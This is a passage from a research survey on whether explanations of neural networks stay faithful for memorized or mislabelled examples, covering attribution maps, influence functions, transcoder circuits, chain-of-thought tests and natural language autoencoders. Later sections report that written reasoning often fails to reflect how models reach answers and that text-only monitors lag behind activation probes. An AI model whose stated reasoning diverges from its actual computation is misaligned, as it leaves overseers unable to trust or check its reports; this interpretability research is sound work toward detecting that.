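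The images in this test came from the test set, so the networks had not memorized them. The experiment shows whether a method is sensitive to what a network learned, but not whether its explanation of a memorized example is right. A companion test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that this test's outcome depends on the data and the task, and that both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass the test when the tasks are redesigned.

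Memorization also complicates stability tests on retrained networks. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that networks trained on the same random labels from different starting weights make different predictions on new images, unlike networks that generalize. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concluded that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". If the same is true of single memorized examples in an otherwise normal network, one retrained network might recognize the dreadful review by the word "Harcourt" and another by "butler". Faithful explanations of the two networks would then differ, and a stability test would count that difference against them.

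### Networks trained on some wrong labels

The closest experiment to the dreadful review is in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020). They trained a convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs and flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For a mislabelled image, they compared this network's attribution map with the map from a network trained on the same image with the correct label. If the two maps look alike, the method is unlikely to help find wrong labels.

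The maps looked alike. Their structural similarity, a measure of visual resemblance where 1 means identical, was between .73 and .99 across all the methods tested, which included gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. The paper gives only this range, so we can't tell which methods did better.

These results do not show that the maps were wrong. The two networks may have used the same parts of the picture to give opposite answers, in which case their maps should look alike, especially if the method drops the sign, as it did for the gradient maps in this study. The network's training accuracy was also only 93.2%, so if most of its errors were on flipped images, it had not memorized most of those images.

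Two maps can also have high structural similarity but rank pixels very differently. Another test in the same paper compared gradient maps for the same clothing pictures from two networks, one trained on digits and the other on clothing. The maps had a structural similarity of .70, but the rank correlation between their pixel scores was close to zero. The paper reports only structural similarity for the mislabelling test, so the pixel rankings there may have differed more than the range suggests.

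Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 to 5 how ready it was to sell. For a network trained entirely on random labels, the median rating was 1 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad maps and 1 with integrated-gradients maps. The testers rejected it mainly because its predictions were wrong, not because of the maps.

No published study appears to have tested whether the faithfulness of ordinary attributions varies with memorization scores. Feldman and Zhang released their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so researchers could run normalized removal tests on images with high and low scores, matched on the finished network's confidence. Until someone does, the claim that explanations of memorized examples are less faithful is a conjecture.

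### Which words had to be memorized

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, take a different approach, which is to explain the memorization score instead of the prediction. Their score is an example's self-influence, an estimate of how much the probability of its recorded label would fall if the example counted slightly less in training. It avoids retraining by using derivatives with respect to the network's weights. For a network with a single weight, the formula reduces to

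self-influence = s² / (p × h)

where p is the probability of the recorded label, s is how fast p changes with the weight, and h is the curvature of the average training loss with respect to the weight. If h is large, the rest of the data holds the weight firmly in place and the example has little influence on itself.

Zheng and Jiang adapt integrated gradients to divide this score among the words. They imagine replacing the review in the training data with a row of blank tokens, then follow a straight line from the blanks to the real words. They assign each word its share of the resulting change in influence.

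They tested the method by blanking out the words with the highest scores and measuring how much the altered review's influence on the original fell. Until almost 90% of the words were gone, it fell much further than when they blanked out random words. This measures faithfulness to the memorization score, not how well an ordinary attribution display explains the prediction. The test covered only the 10% of examples with the highest memorization scores, and the model was DistilBERT with most of its layers frozen.

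The highest-scoring words tended to point away from the label. In a negative review that begins with "tremendous promise" and ends with a sinking ship, the praise received high scores. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative reviews and 15% in the least memorized tenth. Similarly, in a photograph of a dog that looked like a horse, the horse-like body received high scores, while the head, which was typical of a dog, received negative scores.

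For the negative review labelled positive, this method would probably mark "Dreadful" and "bored", the words that made memorization necessary. The ordinary display marks "Harcourt" and "butler", the words that now produce the answer. Both can be accurate, but a reader who confused them would misunderstand the network.

### Naming the training example

Neither display points to the mislabelled record. In *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) distinguish explanations that score the parts of an input from influence-based explanations, which list the training records that led to a prediction. For the dreadful review, a good influence-based explanation would list the review itself first, and anyone who read it would notice the wrong label.

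This kind of explanation also works for inputs outside the network's training data. A new review can't be memorized, but the network's answer to it may depend on a training review that was. For example, if a new review mentions another butler called Harcourt, the network may classify it as positive because of the old mistake. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* uses the term "cross-influence" for the effect of one example on the prediction for another. Some evidence suggests that such effects are common. When Zheng and Jiang removed the most memorized 30% of film-review sentences and retrained, test accuracy fell by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 when they removed a random 30%.

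Influence functions estimate these effects from derivatives, without retraining. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, the main criticism of them is that the theory assumes a loss shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption, so the estimates may differ from what retraining would show. The calculations also take so much computation that Zheng and Jiang cut some of their datasets to 10,000 examples.

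A duplicate can hide an example's influence, just as it lowers the example's memorization score. If the training set contained a second copy of the dreadful review with the same wrong label, both copies could look unimportant.

In a small trial, Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by self-influence to find wrong labels. For 50 mislabelled images, a person would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set, or about 950 of 8,600 images. They caution that the method needs much more testing.

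*Wrapper Boxes* (2023) avoids estimating influence by using prediction models that tie each answer directly to particular training examples, so the examples in the explanation are the ones that determined the answer. The paper treats an explanation as more faithful when it includes more of the examples that support the prediction, and as simpler when it includes fewer, so the two goals conflict. A memorized review is easier to explain this way because it may have only one supporting example, whereas an easy review might have thousands, and a short list of them would be incomplete.

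## Memorized text inside language models: circuits and transcoders

Some researchers try to describe the steps a network takes between input and answer, mostly in language models. Highlighted words and influence-based explanations don't describe these steps. Memorized text is a hard case for the researchers' tools because a model may carry out ordinary steps on the way to a memorized answer, and a tool may show steps the model never took.

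### How researchers find a circuit

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each position separately. These components read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their results to it. An edge connects two components if one can read what the other wrote. Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, has 80,581 such edges. A circuit is a small subset of the components and edges that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour.

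In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits behind a copying task. Given a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". They ran the model on this prompt and on a corrupted one, in which random words replaced the second "A B C", and saved its internal values from both runs. They then reran the original prompt, but sent the value from the corrupted run along one edge. If the output hardly changed, they discarded that edge and tested the next. The remaining edges formed the circuit.

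Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when only the circuit's edges carry the original values. This tests only the model's output, so a circuit can pass and still be wrong about how the model computes that output.

### Transcoders and the wrong route

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks doesn't explain what happens inside each block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explores using transcoders to explain this. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP block, trained to give the same output for the same input, with a penalty that keeps most of its units at zero. Each unit is called a feature and ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as a list of verbs. Researchers replace the blocks with transcoders and trace which features activate which. The resulting circuit describes this replacement model, and researchers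 assume that it also describes the original.

A transcoder may match a block's output on ordinary text but compute it in a different way, and the two may then differ on unusual text. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compares this problem to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah notes that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the block, because it replaces only one step and has to match the original's result at that step.

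### Networks that store data points

Work on small networks suggests what a memorized example might look like inside a model. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each number in the list stood for one feature and was zero with probability .999, so a typical input had about ten features present. The compressed version can be plotted as a point because it has only two numbers.

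When the training set was small, the compressed training examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, while the features were scattered. When the training set was large, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. The network had therefore switched from storing examples to storing features. At intermediate sizes, neither the examples nor the features were arranged as neatly, and the error on new data rose before it fell.

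To follow the switch, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the compressed space each item had to itself:

dimensionality of item i = |hᵢ|² / (sum over all items j of the squared component of hⱼ along hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the item's compressed version. For five equally long arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, the squared components add up to 2.5 times the squared length of one arrow, so each item has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = .4. Five items share two dimensions equally.

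Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the main pattern, although his networks switched to storing features at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. The switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the data. He also tested the effect of duplicating a single example. Two or three copies made no difference, but when one example appeared five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four features, in the place where a fifth feature would normally have been. A network can therefore represent most of its data through general features and still store a repeated example whole.

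Henighan and colleagues expect it is too simple to say that real models overfit by storing data points. But the idea gives researchers something to look for, a feature that responds to only one training example.

### A transcoder that memorizes by itself

Olah's toy model shows why finding such a feature would not settle the matter. The original network in this model memorizes nothing. It computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two neurons per number:

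|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most numbers in the inputs are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs finds almost exactly the same two neurons for each number.

Olah then added a repeated input, p, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, that responded to p and produced p as its output. The features for the three separate numbers stopped responding to p. The transcoder had memorized p, although the network it was supposed to explain had not.

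A simplified version with invented weights shows what the transcoder gains. For inputs without negative numbers, let

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − .6x₂ − .6x₃), with f₂ and f₃ built the same way for x₂ and x₃

f_p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and let each of the three outputs be its own feature plus f_p.

| Input | Network's output | Transcoder's output | Active features, faithful version | Active features, this version |
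|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated input | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (.4, .4, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The penalty on active features favours this version because it handles the common input p with one feature instead of three. It gives the wrong output for (1, 1, 0), but inputs like that are rare when most numbers are zero, so they add little to the average error. In Olah's experiments, datapoint features depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

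The transcoder above gives the correct output for p but computes it differently from the network. A slight increase in x₁ raises only the first output in the network, but it raises all three in the transcoder because they all come from f_p. A researcher who traced the first output through the transcoder would conclude that it depends on x₂ and x₃, which the network never uses to compute it.

To fix this, Olah proposes comparing these dependencies directly. The Jacobian of a block is the table of how much each output changes with each input. During the transcoder's training, Jacobian matching adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original block's. In the example above, six entries differ by 1 at p, so the penalty there is 6. The whole table would be impractical to compute in a large model, so Olah multiplies both tables by random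 vectors and compares the results, which is equivalent on average.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the three repeated numbers were still slightly distorted. Olah expects two difficulties beyond the toy model. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active, which change the Jacobian without contributing much to the output. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because real networks probably spread each feature over several neurons that also serve other features, and this adds small entries to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out.

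He presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it, but it raises a problem for memorized text. A transcoder trained on data similar to the model's benefits most from memorizing the often-repeated passages that the model is also most likely to memorize. A datapoint feature for a famous speech could therefore accurately describe the model or be a product of the transcoder's own training, and its presence alone doesn't show which.

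### Cross-layer transcoders

With ordinary transcoders, something that the model represents in ten successive layers can appear ten times in the circuit. Cross-layer transcoders avoid this repetition by letting a feature detected at one layer write to that layer and every later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, shows that this method can leave out steps that the model actually performs.

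The researchers hand-built a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons, including ReLU(a − b − 1), which gives 1 only when a is true and b is false. The second layer's single neuron adds the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it gives 1 only when both conditions hold.

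A cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reproduced the network's values perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four of them each recognized one of the input combinations for which the answer is "true". The second-layer neuron is essential to the network, but the transcoder's circuit omits that step. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network, one for each layer, recovered the second-layer step.

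The training penalty favors this shortcut. For each feature, the penalty grows with the length of all its outputs joined into one vector. A feature that writes with equal strength to four layers therefore incurs twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

One reader replied that he cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions about unusual inputs. The researchers wanted a stricter standard, because two multiplication methods can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still work differently. The weaker standard could be enough for an overseer who only needs to predict a model's behaviour, but not for one who wants to know whether the model computes an answer or retrieves a memorized one.

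That distinction matters in the team's main example from a real language model, which is how Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, continues the MIT software licence after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The memorized next word is "sell". In a circuit built from ordinary transcoders, features related to selling combined with features for present-tense verbs in a list. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists, and to none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers turned the verb features down, the model's prediction changed from "sell" to "selling", and the verb form changed similarly in a licence they had made up.

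The cross-layer transcoder had no visible counterpart to these verb features. Its circuit ran almost directly from the individual words to the answer, which makes the prediction look like pure memorization, while the other tool makes the same prediction look like mostly general grammar. The steering experiment supports the grammar account, but the researchers say they can't rule out memorization because nobody knows the true circuit.

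In a discussion of the work, one of the researchers also said that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized sequences, which he had expected to be the simplest. The team could not yet explain why. He gave no failure rate and did not name the model or the texts, so his remark is a lead for further research and not yet evidence about how often these tools fail.

In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested cross-layer transcoders on a known mechanism in GPT-2 Small. The results largely confirmed that transcoders can find meaningful structure, but also hinted that different tools may break a computation down differently.

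### Models that memorize a wrong answer and still do the sum

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used tasks where a memorized answer and a computed one are easy to tell apart. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the answers with wrong ones, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit in the same place, so the model could fit these answers only by memorizing them.

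Early in training, the model gave the correct sum, 5485, for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although their correct answers were not in its training data. It started switching to the recorded answers only after about 5,000 training steps. The invented "dreadful" review follows the same pattern. Du and colleagues point out that some networks do the reverse, memorizing first and generalizing much later.

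The model memorized the wrong answers almost perfectly, but it still partly added the numbers before producing them. The researchers found this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. They looked only at the first digit. At layer 2, the logit lens gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

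Their other task asks questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data state separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. Some training questions had a random person as the answer. A model that has memorized such an answer does not need to identify Drew. But memorized answers became much less likely when the researchers removed the information about the intermediate person from the model's internal values, though the drop was smaller than for new questions that the model had to work out.

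They also extracted one circuit for memorized answers and another for new questions. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new questions appeared to be a subset of the memorization circuit. In the addition model, memorization worked through small changes to existing neurons. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. The sum 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but its recorded answer was 6108. The neuron's activation on this example fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards.

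This could easily mislead someone who reads the intermediate steps. Suppose a training question about Adam was mislabelled with the answer Ruth, and the model memorized it. An auditor who examines the middle layers finds Drew, who is Adam's mentor, and may also confirm that removing Drew makes the answer less likely. Both observations are accurate, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude from them that the model found the mentor and then looked up the mentor's crush. Finding all the components of the ordinary circuit wouldn't rule out memorization either, since the memorization circuit seems to contain them too.

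Explaining the answer as a table lookup would mislead in the opposite way, because it would leave out a step that the answer partly depended on. The auditor would do better to compare the answer the middle layers point to with the model's final answer. If the middle layers point to Helen and the final answer is Ruth, something later in the network has overridden the general computation. This check fails when the memorized answer is correct, because the middle layers and the final answer then agree.

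The models had only four or eight layers and had no previous training on ordinary text. Du and colleagues warn that larger models, and models that write out their reasoning before answering, might behave differently.

### Circuits for word-for-word recall

Memorizing a passage differs from memorizing a wrong label because general knowledge of language often supports the same next word. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) applied the logit lens to memorized and unmemorized text. For both, the probability of the next word rose slowly through the early layers and jumped in the later ones, so a late jump is not a sign of memorization. Memorized words had a clear lead in the later layers, often by more than .5, and were highly predictable well before the final layer. In the addition model, the memorized answer emerged mainly at the final layer,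 perhaps because it had to displace a correct one.

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) looked for the circuits involved in recall. They found 4,047 Wikipedia passages where GPT-Neo-125M, given 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model stopped following the original. In a passage about a South Korean fencer, for example, the model continued with "who" where the original had a full stop.

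Lasy and colleagues used these turning points to look for the edges that start recall and the edges that keep it going once the model has been given the next memorized token. The circuit for starting recall had 141 edges, or 0.43% of the model's total, and the circuit for continuing it had 14. When they replaced the values on the 141 edges, the model's accuracy on continuing memorized passages fell from 97% to about 13%, so the circuit for starting recall also affects whether recall continues. The 14-edge circuit had much less effect on whether recall started.

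Stopping recall also worked on other kinds of text. Replacing the values on the 14 edges cut accuracy on memorized passages from 77.6% to 10.2% for computer code and from 90.5% to 4.5% for web pages. Making the model return to a memorized passage was harder. On web pages, the same circuit raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 23.8%.

Recall may therefore depend on the small circuit even if the passage isn't stored there. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger may start recall while the stored text is spread through the model, and they doubt that 14 edges are the complete mechanism. Both circuits also did badly when the researchers replaced internal values with zeros or averages instead of values from carefully matched prompts. An explanation that works with only one kind of replacement is weak evidence of how the model normally works.

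### When different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can suggest a difference where there is none, as well as hide a real one between reciting and computing. They asked whether language models copy rare words by a different mechanism from common ones. Because word frequency is a rough stand-in for training history, a different mechanism would suggest that explanations should depend on that history.

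They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of the Pythia models, and added a mixed control group. They extracted three circuits for each group in each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. The circuits looked specialized. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were bigger.

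To test what the differences did, the researchers then started with the edges common to all five groups, added the edges found only for one group, and measured how much accuracy improved on that group's words and on the other groups' words. Edges found only for rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by .756 on the group's own words and by .733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across the five models, that share ranged from 81% to 97%.

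To check that their method could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorized table. Six models learned both rules, and a separate test showed that they relied on different components for each. The table below compares them with Pythia-1.4B. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct edges across both.

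| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Benefit that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency groups, Pythia-1.4B | .39 | .37 | 97% |
| Copying and memorized table, six small models | .79 | .21 | −6% |

The extra edges for copying didn't help with the memorized table, and those for the table didn't help with copying. Memorization can therefore involve a separate mechanism, and this method can find it in a simple case. In the addition and mentor tasks, however, memorization was built on the general computation. The small models that memorized the table had to ignore the rest of the prompt whenever they used it, which may have made separate mechanisms more likely.

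Most of the apparent specialization by word frequency came from the search itself. When several paths through a model can do the same job, small differences between prompts affect which one the search keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search in Pythia-1.4B with new prompts from the same frequency band. Even then, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the others' prompts.

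One result seems to point the other way. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits extracted from the two rarest bands had 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from the two most common bands had 71.7% accuracy on rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. The difference also reversed in four of the five models when they repeated the study with a grammar task that required choosing between "is" and "are".

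Word frequency did affect timing. The models settled on their final answer after 78% to 90% of their layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. This resembles the finding that difficult examples have a high prediction depth. Here, though, the same mechanism appears to produce both the earlier and later answers, so a prediction that settles late doesn't necessarily need a different kind of explanation.

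The study also affects how to interpret the overlap between circuits in *Reason to Rote*, because the number of edges two circuits share doesn't establish whether they perform the same computation. Removing the intermediate person in that paper's experiment changed the memorized answers, which is stronger evidence of a shared computation. Frequency is also different from memorization, and Bayat Makou and colleagues tested circuits made of heads and blocks, not transcoder features. Feature circuits may not vary in the same way, so if the feature circuit for a memorized passage looked different, it would be unclear whether the difference came from the model or from the method used to find the circuit.

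## Explanations written in words, for easy and hard examples

Anyone can ask a language model to explain its answer, and the explanation is easier to read than a circuit or a row of coloured words. But the same model also generates the explanation, so it can sound sensible without describing how the model reached the answer.

### GPT-3 and human writers

Only one published study appears to have sorted written explanations by training dynamics. In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on the WinoGrande puzzles and ranked the puzzles by the model's confidence on its data map. They had people explain the correct answers to the 500 easiest puzzles, the 500 hardest and 100 from the middle. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) explained 100 of the easy puzzles and 100 of the hard ones. Its prompt included the correct answer and five similar puzzles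 with explanations written by people.

Each explanation had to be a general rule about X and Y. In one easy sentence, Katrina can afford a new car because she has a high-paying job. The human rule was that people with such jobs can afford expensive purchases, and GPT-3 wrote a very similar rule about new cars. In a hard sentence, Justin spends less on dog food than Eric because Justin has a puppy. The human writer explained that a puppy eats less than a dog. GPT-3's rule, that anyone with a Y at home will spend less on Y, doesn't explain why Justin spends less.

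Three people judged each explanation on its grammar, how well it supported the answer and how widely its rule would apply. GPT-3's grammar matched the human writers' at every level of difficulty. On easy sentences, GPT-3's explanations supported the answer about as well as the human ones, but the human writers won more comparisons on generality, by 20 percentage points. On hard sentences, the human writers led by 40 points on support and 38 on generality. They also struggled with these sentences, and only about two-thirds of their rules were acceptably general. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap, because Saha and colleagues dropped hard sentences whose recorded answer the human writers disputed.

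The study measured plausibility, not faithfulness. GPT-3 was given the answer it had to explain, so its explanation could not reflect a decision of its own. The difficulty ranking came from RoBERTa. Saha and colleagues think it very unlikely that RoBERTa's easiest sentences are GPT-3's hardest, but they did not measure difficulty for GPT-3 itself. They also did not sample ambiguous sentences separately, because the most ambiguous ones were typically among the hardest. The result therefore can't be compared directly with the finding that attribution methods agree most on ambiguous examples. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3, and the gap may be much smaller for current ones.

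### Explanations that help predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests faithfulness by measuring whether a model's explanation of one answer helps predict that model's answers to similar questions. For example, a model reads a patient's profile, predicts heart disease and explains why. A second model then guesses what the first will answer for another patient, whose profile differs in at most two features. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.

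normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the second model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is .10 / .30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

Most of this gain remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A sensible reason for an answer is useful whichever model wrote it, and only this small drop suggests that models have information about themselves that other models lack.

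Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to guess wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

The average gain was 6.0% on such moral dilemmas and 42.8% on predicting diabetes. These main results compare datasets, not easy and hard questions. The dataset is at best a stand-in for a training record, and a poor one here because moral dilemmas have no correct answer to learn. A direct comparison of easy and hard questions would need many easy ones, because if the second model is already right 95% of the time without an explanation, few errors remain to fix and the normalized gain becomes noisy.

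Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a stricter test. They asked two versions of Tulu-2, an openly available language model, to name the word that mattered most for a text's sentiment, then hid that word and checked whether the model's prediction changed. It changed in 12% of cases for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. After fine-tuning on explanations built with a deletion method, these figures rose to 30% and 26%.

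Removing even the word that the deletion method ranked highest changed the prediction in only 34% and 30% of the sampled texts. In the other texts, a model could name the most influential word correctly and still fail the test. As in other removal tests, redundant evidence could lower the scores for easy texts, but Doi and colleagues did not compare easy texts with hard ones.

### Written reasoning on easier and harder questions

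Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much this text determines the answer. They took questions a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the model reached the right answer anyway, the altered step had not determined it.

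The table shows how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its ordinary accuracy on the same question set in brackets. This accuracy substitutes for a training record, but only roughly, because every set mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions.

| Question set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
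| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Each model followed the error more often on the sets where it was less accurate. Jia and Mu treat the DeepSeek model as a partial exception because it followed fewer errors on MMLU than on school mathematics, but it was also more accurate on MMLU. Accuracy doesn't fully explain how often models followed the error, though. Llama was about as accurate on school mathematics as Gemma was on BIG-Bench Hard, yet Llama followed the error in 12% of cases and Gemma in 41%.

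Jia and Mu consider the comparison within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because all its questions have the same four-choice format. Gemma followed the error in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for global facts. The BIG-Bench Hard figures are less reliable. Two people checked a random sample and found a rate of 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found rates of 15% for MMLU and 0% for school mathematics, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same.

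These results concern whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation. A model that ignores an error in an easy sum may have redone the sum, and its original reasoning could still have been an accurate account of its computation. Jia and Mu also note that a subject's difficulty may correlate with how often its material occurs in the training data. Such a correlation would make their result more relevant to the question of training history, but they did not measure it.

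A model may also settle on its answer before its written reasoning states it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify the final answer while the model was still reasoning. It compared them with a monitor that read only the text. On MMLU questions, the probes identified the answer earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family. In smaller models, the probes had less of an advantage over the monitor, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. The same questions are easier for a larger model, so this fits Jia and Mu's pattern, with model size standing in for a training record.

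*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model from that family. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe identified the final answer 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it later rejected, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer 30% of the time. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. The paper does not claim that its result contradicts the earlier finding.

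The problem also persists on harder questions. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), between 32% and 67% of the reasoning on harder benchmarks came after the model's predicted answer last changed. That text did not change the answer, though some of it may be useful checking.

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, human experts judged reasoning to be less faithful on hard questions. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models. On logic puzzles, they judged 18% of the reasoning unfaithful for easy problems and 38% for hard ones. On biology questions, they judged 20% unfaithful for familiar kinds of question and 74% for unfamiliar ones. The paper adds that very easy problems can also produce unfaithful reasoning, because the model justifies an answer it already has. Difficulty and familiarity here describe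 the questions, so they are again proxies for a training record.

The experts could not see the models' computations, so they looked for signs in the text, most often skipped steps. Hard problems give a model more chances to skip a step. Wrong answers may also account for part of the difference. By the paper's counts, the experts judged reasoning unfaithful in 185 of 790 correct answers (23%) and 204 of 393 wrong ones (52%). But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which used a computed measure of faithfulness, found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, though less faithful answers tended to come with greater uncertainty.

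The two sets of results are compatible because explanations can be more faithful on hard questions by one test and less faithful by another. On an easy question, the text can be clear even though the model didn't need it, while on a hard one the model may depend on text that has gaps.

### Translating activations into text

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, repeatedly answered 48 to a math problem even though its written calculations kept arriving at 24. Its developers suspected that it had memorized problems with wrong answers. They could not tell from its written reasoning whether this was true, so they examined the model's activations with a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

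A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives the activation at one position in a text, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Both start as copies of the model under study. They first train on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each activation, and training rewards those from which the reconstructor recovers the numbers best. The usual measure of success is

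variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The initial training on summaries gave about .3 to .4, and the finished tools reached .6 to .8.

The tool has helped researchers find real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and this led the developers to training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

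But many of the descriptions' claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of the Opus 4.6 tool's claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the tool correctly identified the theme but named a source that the passage never mentioned.

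An invented example shows how the training can reward this. Suppose four numbers in an activation stand for, in order, Korean history, the presence of a king's name, King Jungjong, and King Sejong. The passage names Jungjong, and its activation is (.9, .4, .2, 0).

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Korean history, names King Jungjong (true) | (.9, .4, .2, 0) | 0 |
| Korean history, names King Sejong (false) | (.9, .4, 0, .2) | .08 |
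| Korean history (true but vague) | (.9, 0, 0, 0) | .20 |
| A bread recipe (false) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1.01 |

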